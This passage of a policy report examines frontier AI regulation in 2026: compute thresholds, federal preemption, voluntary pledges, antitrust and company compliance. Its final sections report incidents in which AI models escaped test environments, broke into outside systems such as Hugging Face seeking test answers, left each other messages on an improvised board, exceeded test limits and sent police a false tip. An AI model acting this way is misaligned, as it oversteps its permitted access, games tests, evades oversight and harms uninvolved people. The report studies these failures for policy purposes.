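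| The main training run | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Fine-tuning by the developer before or after release | Research whose only product is what the staff learned |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples that the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a larger "parent" model from which the developer distils this one |

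Companies may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%. A company that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ might therefore be using almost 1.2 × 10²⁵, and would have to keep checking during training.

California counts the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. Its statute has no list like the Commission's, and it is unclear whether generating synthetic data counts. The same model could therefore have different totals under the EU and California rules, which also set different thresholds.

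### Where the line misses

Any fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as developers learn to get more from each operation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of their computation had typically been too high.

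If Kaplan's count matches the legal one, most of these models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had begun training even one model above the threshold, but the law's reporting duty for new models would not apply to those below it. Anthropic may publish the same information anyway, but a less careful company would not have to, and outsiders whose estimates are unreliable might not be able to tell whether its models exceeded the threshold.

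A lower compute threshold would probably cover more of these models. David Sacks objected to such a threshold in October 2026, when an Anthropic draft bill circulating in Congress treated models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

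The arithmetic supports part of this objection. The guidelines assume that an Nvidia H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of that in training. At this rate, 10²⁵ operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips. Assuming, for illustration, that a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run would cost about $11 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $110 million. As chips improve, more companies will be able to reach either threshold.

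A fixed threshold can thus become too high and too low at the same time. Suppose, again for illustration, that each year developers need only a third as many operations as the year before to reach a given ability. A dangerous ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in just over two years, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss it. Meanwhile, start-ups with cheaper chips might cross the threshold with models far behind the frontier.

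Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, creates another problem. A company could use 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a large model, keep it in-house, and sell a smaller model distilled from it. Under the EU guidelines, the large model's training would not count towards the smaller one's total, even though much of the smaller model's ability came from it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

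Legislators can reduce these errors by adding other tests. The revenue test in California's law spares most start-ups from the law's fullest duties, which addresses much of Sacks's concern, but it also spares a laboratory that raises billions from investors and sells nothing. The EU lets companies contest the presumption and the Commission designate a powerful model below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold itself, while a California state department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

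A computation threshold is probably best used to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide which further duties apply. A company just above the threshold would then pay for some tests and, if its model proved unremarkable, little else. This would work badly if developers could easily make their models do poorly on the tests, since they would have a reason to do so to avoid the further duties.

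### Whether federal law should replace state law

Congress has tried to preempt state AI laws without agreeing on a federal law to replace them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a version of it from the bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so its effect depends on court rulings and on how much states want the money.

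The bills of 2026 offer federal rules in exchange for limits on state regulation. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which led to the FRONTIER Act in July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks that also cover risks from internal use. Developers could be liable for up to $1 million a day for violations. For three years, states could not regulate the development of AI models, but they could still regulate how people use the models.

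Trahan's office argued that standards for transparency, audits and whistleblowers "can be better implemented at the federal level", and that state attorneys general could still enforce them. Supporters of a single national rule can also argue that frontier models are sold nationwide, so the strictest state in effect sets policy for people who cannot vote there. A federal agency can also draw on secret intelligence about cyberattacks and biological weapons that a state office would never see.

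Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argues that the draft would turn the states' current minimum into a federal maximum, leaving nobody able to respond quickly to new harms. The three-year limit partly addresses this concern because the states would eventually regain their powers. But three years is a long time in AI, and Congress could extend the limit.

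The burden of having several state laws on frontier safety seems small so far. California and New York set different deadlines for reporting incidents, but a company can satisfy both by meeting the shorter one. The burden would become serious if states required incompatible tests, or if one of them demanded approval before release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees more room for federal preemption on ordinary subjects such as content labels and deepfakes, but would allow only the narrowest preemption of frontier safety laws. On present evidence, that distinction is sensible. A state that gives up its power over catastrophic risks should at least get a federal rule that covers the same risks and that an agency can update.

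Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, failed that test. The bill would have preempted the California, New York and Illinois laws without ever letting the Commerce Department set standards for outside evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Evaluators could have certified themselves, whereas FRONTIER would license them. Hashim did think the draft handled company security and the dangers of automated AI research better than FRONTIER does.

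The draft also made it hard to stop a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the government could act only against an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Imminence would be hard to prove for a model that could teach someone to make a biological weapon, because the attack might come many months later. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have given no special weight to the department's judgement. The draft required the court to consider the harm of blocking the model, but not the harm of leaving it available.

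Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved, since the government had abruptly used export controls against it in June. A law could meet that concern by allowing a short emergency halt and then requiring the government to justify it in court, where a judge would weigh the harm on both sides. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

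### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks later, on November 30, Dario Amodei published an outline for federal legislation that goes much further than the draft. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five principles:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
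2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit, such as a waiting period, would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement.
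5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei wants the government to follow "a well-defined administrative process" when it blocks a model, without secret or arbitrary decisions. This keeps the October draft's emphasis on procedure but drops its requirement that the government win in court first. The principles would also cover training and internal use, closing the gap that lets a company avoid most duties by not selling its strongest model.

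Risk assessments and embedded evaluators need not slow a company much. A waiting period and a limit on the industry's rate of progress are meant to slow development, so the size of the lead over China matters for these two measures. Amodei would combine them with export controls on chips, blocks on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection against theft and distillation. The limit on progress, which is the fifth principle, is the least developed. A regulator would have to measure progress to limit it, and Kaplan's figures suggest that counting training computation would not be enough.

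On preemption, Amodei now says that federal law should be "primarily" a minimum and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". Those qualifications would allow something like the October draft, so the text of a future bill will matter more than the principle. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new law. He partly agrees with Sacks on this, but wants an approval regime as well as liability.

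Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also asked for strict limits. Some critics see the proposals as an attempt at regulatory capture. Mowshowitz supports Amodei on preemption and liability but worries that the essay assumes good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. If that assumption is wrong, a law built on all five principles would still be too weak.

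### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats will control both the House and the Senate from January. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, said AI would be a top priority for the new majority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, said that voters had shown they were unhappy about AI, and that some Republicans might now work with Democrats on safety.

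President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto any AI regulation, and considers a bipartisan law possible but unlikely. But Trump has accepted that some regulation is necessary, and the three largest American AI developers have asked for limits. A bill somewhat stricter than the light-touch law Londoño favours may therefore still have a chance.

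Preemption of state AI laws is the most obvious thing for the administration and Democrats to trade. The administration has wanted to restrain these laws since 2025 but could not get this from the Senate without offering something in return. Democrats could offer a narrow preemption of frontier laws in exchange for mandatory testing and a regulator with the power to stop a dangerous model. They have little reason to settle quickly for less, because the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1 whether or not Congress acts. Each new state law makes a federal deal more attractive to companies that want a single national rule.

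## Agreeing rules with the companies

Until Congress passes a law, most of what the federal government asks of frontier developers depends on agreements that the companies can leave. Officials can reach such an agreement in weeks. Europe also negotiates with companies, but those talks are about how to meet legal duties the companies already have.

### The first pledges

In July 2023 seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the White House. They would test new models for dangers before release, partly with outside experts, and protect unreleased models from theft. They would also share information about risks and develop ways to label AI-generated content. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented the promises as a step toward an executive order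 and bipartisan legislation. The companies agreed to start immediately, but they did not promise to hold back a model if tests found it dangerous.

The commitments that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more specific. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out how much risk from a model was too much. It also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level, but each company chose its own limit and judged for itself whether it had reached it. California's SB 53 later legally required large developers to publish a framework.

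Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, also signed in Seoul. American law applies to a Chinese company only when it does business in the United States or depends on American technology, but anyone willing can sign a pledge. This matters to the race claim because neither side falls behind by making a promise that developers in both countries make and keep.

Governments asked less of companies at later summits. The New Delhi declaration of 2026 stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", wording that MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, considers close to the Trump administration's position. Governments returned to the subject of safety that November, agreeing in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone.

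### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act leaves most details of its systemic-risk duties to a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. Roughly a thousand participants from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment on successive drafts, and model developers also had their own workshops with the drafters. The final text came out on July 10, 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties began.

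The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for models with systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter must write a framework for managing risk and assess at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must send the AI Office a report on each new model and normally has to bring in independent evaluators. It must also report serious incidents within fixed periods, as short as two days when a model has disrupted critical infrastructure.

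Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Signing the code doesn't change a company's legal duties, but it changes how the Commission checks compliance. The Commission mainly looks at whether signatories follow the code, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets fines. Meta, which did not sign, has to defend its own methods and can expect more questions. The code is the clearest example of co-regulation for frontier AI, because companies had a large part in writing it but are still bound by the law if they refuse to sign.

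### Testing agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small office within the Commerce Department's standards agency, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after release, and work with it on testing methods and ways to reduce risk. The Trump administration renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. CAISI made new testing agreements with developers in May 2026.

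Unlike a pledge, a testing agreement gives officials their own evidence. The quality of that evidence depends on how much access they get. Officials who can test a model only with its safeguards on will not learn what someone who stole the model could do after removing them, and a week is too short to try many methods of attack. CAISI also has no power to block a release, so a company that dislikes the findings can release the model anyway.

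The European Commission also reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Claude Mythos, which it confirmed on June 1, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The Commission could not yet fine anyone under the Act's rules for models, so an agreement was probably the quickest way to get access to it.

### The order of June 2, 2026

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier AI on May 21, 2026, but rejected the draft hours beforehand. It would have invited developers to give the government access to powerful new models for up to 90 days before other outside organisations received them. Ferren and Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, report that the draft was rejected because of worries that such a long review would make American developers less competitive with China. Companies also feared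 that a voluntary review would later become compulsory. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) adds that David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns.

Trump signed a revised order in private on June 2. The review period was now at most 30 days, though some in the industry had wanted 14. Most of the rest of the order stayed the same. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that Sacks might have won a delay but had "lost the war", and that the fear of a later mandate remained.

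Under the order, several agencies develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered". The developer of a covered model may then give the government up to 30 days' access before it releases the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get the model early so they can protect critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, banks and utilities, before attackers have anything comparable. Because the 30 days come before the release to partners, the public may have to wait longer.

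Ferren doubts that this head start will be enough. Finding a flaw is often easier than getting every school district and water plant to install the patch, and the federal government has cut its cybersecurity staff. Researchers have also used open-weight models to reproduce some of Mythos's methods for finding flaws. If attackers can soon do the same, a 30-day review gives little protection unless organisations use those days to fix their systems.

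Law firms that advise AI companies disagree on how much weight to give the word "voluntary". Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or official clearance for a model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) puts more emphasis on the permanent processes the order creates, including the classified tests and the review period. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) says the order could become the basis for more substantial oversight and suggests that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans.

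A voluntary review can become compulsory in practice without any change to its text. Once most large developers take part, refusing looks suspicious, and government buyers and insurers may ask whether a model has been reviewed. Officials may also have other ways to punish a company that stays out, and any developer thinking of refusing would remember the export controls on Anthropic's models. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as continuing the administration's habit of governing through broad executive discretion. On this view, the companies' fear of a mandate was reasonable.

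The administration finished the detailed framework in August and presented it to the companies at the White House on August 4. It did not publish the framework, so outsiders know about it from press reports. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks. The article also cites a person familiar with the briefing, who said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. Officials from several parts of the administration then examine it in a secure environment.

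Two reported details affect the argument about delay. First, the company's own employees would have limited access to the model during the review. This would prevent some of the harm a model could do inside a company, a danger that most other rules don't cover. It would also slow the company's work, because engineers could not fully use the model in their next project while they waited. Second, the framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Nolan notes that this excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most. The omission may help American companies that publish open-weight models by sparing them the wait, or it may hurt them if customers come to prefer models the government has reviewed.

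Critics with very different views of regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook only companies can read does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats complained about a lack of clarity. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work where the public could question it. There is a good case for keeping the hacking tests secret, but not for hiding which models the framework covers or how long a review may take.

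### The White House Accord

Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, 17 days after Amodei called for a slowdown. The company leaders were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

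The text is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and fills one page, not counting the signatures. It lists "four layers of controls and audits", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes almost in full.

The first layer is "robust internal controls" that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways", which had already happened at three of the six companies. But the accord does not define "robust" or set any level of model ability at which a company must do more.

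Under the second layer, an internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. As Braithwaite found in other industries, such a team's effectiveness depends on whether managers can overrule it or cut its budget. The accord doesn't address either point.

The third layer, the most important one for outsiders, is that each company should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company chooses the auditor and decides what the controls are meant to do, so an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as intended. The quoted wording also doesn't specify how much the auditor may see or whether the results will be made public.

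Under the fourth layer, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems. The committee could have real power at a company whose board can dismiss the chief executive, but it is likely to have less at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes.

Connor Martin used to negotiate national security agreements with companies for the US Treasury. The law required those agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Martin applies the same test to the accord. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Martin argues that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The companies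 used "will" only when they agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The accord may be a little firmer than that. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the signatories thought it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law, but committed to them regardless. Even so, the commitment has no penalty and no deadline, so a company that appoints its first auditor in 2029 will not have broken it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and might do so if one falsely claimed to have had an audit, but a belief about what companies should do is a poor basis for a case. The accord also doesn't give the government or the auditor power to stop a release. The board committee comes closest to having that power, since it could insist that the company fix a problem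 before release.

Much of the accord was already normal practice for the leading developers. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that they already had internal controls, which do not always work. The OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face incident had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. The accord could still help if it persuades a company with weaker practices to catch up.

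Those who signed or welcomed the accord described it differently. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The NSA was already deciding which models to review, and putting the force under Clayton moved federal oversight of AI further towards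 the intelligence agencies and away from the civilian body that Trahan wants.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Even if the heads of several frontier companies think development is too fast, money is one obstacle to their agreeing to slow it. Martin notes that Anthropic made an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, so it badly needs new customers. Spending on safety makes business sense only if the next dollar spent on it earns as much as the next dollar spent on a more capable model.

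Suppose two developers each have a new model ready and could hold it back for two months of further testing. If both wait, each loses $200 million in sales but gains $500 million from the lower risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, leaving it $300 million better off than if both had released at once. But if only one waits, the other takes $1 billion of its business. Each therefore does better by releasing, whatever the other does, and both miss out on the $300 million. (The figures are invented, but any figures with the same ranking of gains would lead to the same result.) A contract with a large penalty for early release would solve the problem, but American antitrust law is an obstacle to such an agreement.

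The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally condemn agreements among competitors to fix prices or limit output without weighing their benefits. An agreement among AI companies not to release a stronger model before March would closely resemble a limit on output. Companies that violate the Act can be fined up to $100 million, their executives can be imprisoned for up to ten years, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

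The companies could argue that they had acted for public safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. A professional society had banned engineers from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. Antitrust authorities have also acted against agreements that slow down a technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement held back a safer product, whereas a slowdown in AI might make products safer. Even so, the case shows that regulators expect companies to compete on the pace of development as well as on price.

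Each company can still legally slow down on its own. Sharing testing methods or warnings about a newly discovered danger carries much less legal risk than agreeing on release dates. American law also protects joint lobbying, even for a law that would restrict competition, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could safely ask Washington together for strict limits that would be legally risky to agree among themselves.

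Amodei has asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that developers can work together on safety. According to Martin, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were reportedly already in talks in September. Martin thinks that Trump's signature on the accord, which promises regular meetings, could plausibly signal that federal enforcers would not object. But such a signal gives little protection, because it does not bind state attorneys general, private plaintiffs, the European Commission or the next administration. Companies that wanted to agree on a waiting period would need a statutory exemption. The Korean War-era Defense Production Act offers a model. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors, requires officials to attend the meetings, and gives companies that follow the agreements a defence against antitrust suits.

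The objection to any waiver is that it would license a cartel. Training frontier models costs billions, so companies that agreed to train them less often would save a lot of money even if nobody became safer. They would also have less reason to cut prices if no competitor could bring out a better model. They could also agree on safety standards that smaller companies could not afford to meet. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, called the country "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs". Baasch was praising the way the labs keep overtaking one another, which a joint slowdown would reduce.

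This objection is strong against a general waiver but weaker against a narrow exemption. Congress could limit the exemption to safety tests and a fixed waiting period, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, admit smaller developers, and have it expire after two years unless renewed. Congress could also avoid the problem by imposing the waiting period itself, because a company that obeys a law has not made an agreement with its competitors.

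### Reading a negotiated text

One advantage of negotiated rules is speed. The White House had its accord within three weeks of Amodei's essay, and the June order led to a working framework in about two months, whereas the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. Negotiation also gives officials access to what companies know. Nguyen points out that only the labs that build frontier models can see what those models can do, so government needs the labs' cooperation to find out. Ferren expects the labs to take part in the voluntary reviews, if only to avoid stricter regulation. This supports Ayres and Braithwaite's view that cooperation works best when a tougher law is a real possibility.

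Both sides can also revise an agreement quickly when the technology changes. But they can weaken it just as quickly, and if the text is secret, as with the August framework, the public may never find out.

The arrangements differ most in what happens to a company that does nothing.

| Arrangement | Date for acting | Outside check | If a company does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | At once, with no later deadlines | Some testing by outside experts | Bad publicity |
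| Seoul commitments, 2024 | February 2025, for the frameworks | None that a company had to accept | Bad publicity |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | The AI Act's dates, plus fixed periods for reporting incidents | The AI Office, and normally independent evaluators | It must meet the Act's duties another way or risk a fine |
| June 2026 order | None | Government testing, if the company takes part | No formal penalty |
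| White House Accord, 2026 | None | An auditor the company chooses | Bad publicity |

A reader can find most weaknesses in such an agreement by looking at its verbs, its dates and who checks compliance. "Will publish" is a promise that can be tested, while "should", "aim to" and "work towards" are not. A duty without a date may never fall due. An outside check means little if the company selects the checker, controls what the checker sees and keeps the findings to itself.

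The accord's third layer could pass this test with a few changes. It might read: "From March 1, 2027, the company will not release a new frontier model until an auditor from a list kept by the Commerce Department has tested it and its safeguards. The company will publish the auditor's conclusions within 30 days of release." A company could still break this pledge, but everyone would know when it had. It would also burden companies more than the original wording, because a release might have to wait for the auditor.

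## Checking whether companies keep their promises and shape the rules

The White House commitments of 2023 have been in place longer than any other pledge on frontier AI, so they are the best way to check what voluntary promises achieve. The incidents of 2026 have since tested how companies behave when a safety problem delays them.

### The record on the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that eventually signed the commitments. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of them separately scored every company on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

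The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. Among the later signatories of the White House Accord, Meta scored 67% and Nvidia 50%. xAI had not signed in 2023.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the trained parameters. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but that is too high to fit with 11 zeros and no full marks.) Protecting the weights is the promise that matters most to the race claim, because a rival that steals them gets the leader's model without building it. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated content, but many companies passed only because their models didn't make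 images or sound.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might guard its weights well and have good security reasons for not describing how, although at least one company published enough to pass each security question. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

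The study also cannot show how much the pledge changed companies' behavior. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the promises better. If so, some of that group's score reflects practices that predate the pledge.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks a panel of outside experts to grade companies on safety. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba) got a D or slightly lower. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than today's. These grades depend more on judgement than the yes-or-no scores do, and the institute takes a side in the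 dispute. Still, both exercises put OpenAI and Anthropic near the top, and both companies had serious incidents the following year.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had turned off their usual safeguards and given them no direct internet access. The models got out of the test environment anyway and broke into Hugging Face, looking for the answers to the test.

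Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it in the week of July 13. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that the agents were its own. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack when the two companies got in touch.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) says the company's technical report of August 26 describes two missed chances to respond earlier. Around the end of May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another on an improvised board. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the board, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI accepted that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles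 in unintended ways.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the attack because they thought the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. If the account of the emails is right, this is the kind of case Braithwaite expected self-regulation to handle badly.

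Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI eventually delayed its Astra model and, in September, paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. So a company may act decisively under public pressure after ignoring a similar warning in private.

Probably no law required OpenAI to report what it saw in May and June. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, adds that Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI mainly blamed, an internal research prototype. If a 15-day reporting duty had applied to any escape from a test environment, OpenAI would have had to tell the state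 by about mid-June, several weeks before the attack.

### Anthropic's disclosures

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. It found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

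While gathering material in August for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some transcripts. These contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The January case might have stayed hidden longer if an outside reviewer had not asked for the records.

Anthropic disclosed more cases on October 9. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip about having seen someone near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic had forbidden the model to create accounts or enter personal data, but not to submit forms. The site marked the tip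 as spam and nobody investigated it. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police said they first heard about it when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after it happened. They called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring works.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found another case in its own tests, where it had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on August 4, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on October 23.

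| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 2026, after warning signs from late May | Hugging Face, and OpenAI's own security team | Week of July 13. OpenAI identified its models on July 21. |
| Claude breaks into an outside system | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August, while preparing records for METR | September 9 |
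| Mythos 5 exceeds the limits of a government test | July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | August 4 |
| Claude sends police a false tip | July 18, 2026 | Anthropic | October 9 |

The public learned of an incident within weeks when an outsider had noticed it. When only the company could have noticed it, the delay ranged from nearly three months to more than seven. Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, but the likely reason is that a company can't report incidents it hasn't looked for. The state laws share this weakness. Their deadlines start when a company discovers or learns of an incident, so a company that never searches its records cannot miss a deadline. A law could fix this by also requiring regular searches.

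The total number of incidents is harder to interpret. Mills reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of model behavior that an evaluator would consider problematic. Most had caused no known harm. Some came from tests designed to make models misbehave, and the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. Anthropic's figures show one model trying to escape in 1.5% of runs, but these were runs in which the model could not finish the task any other way.

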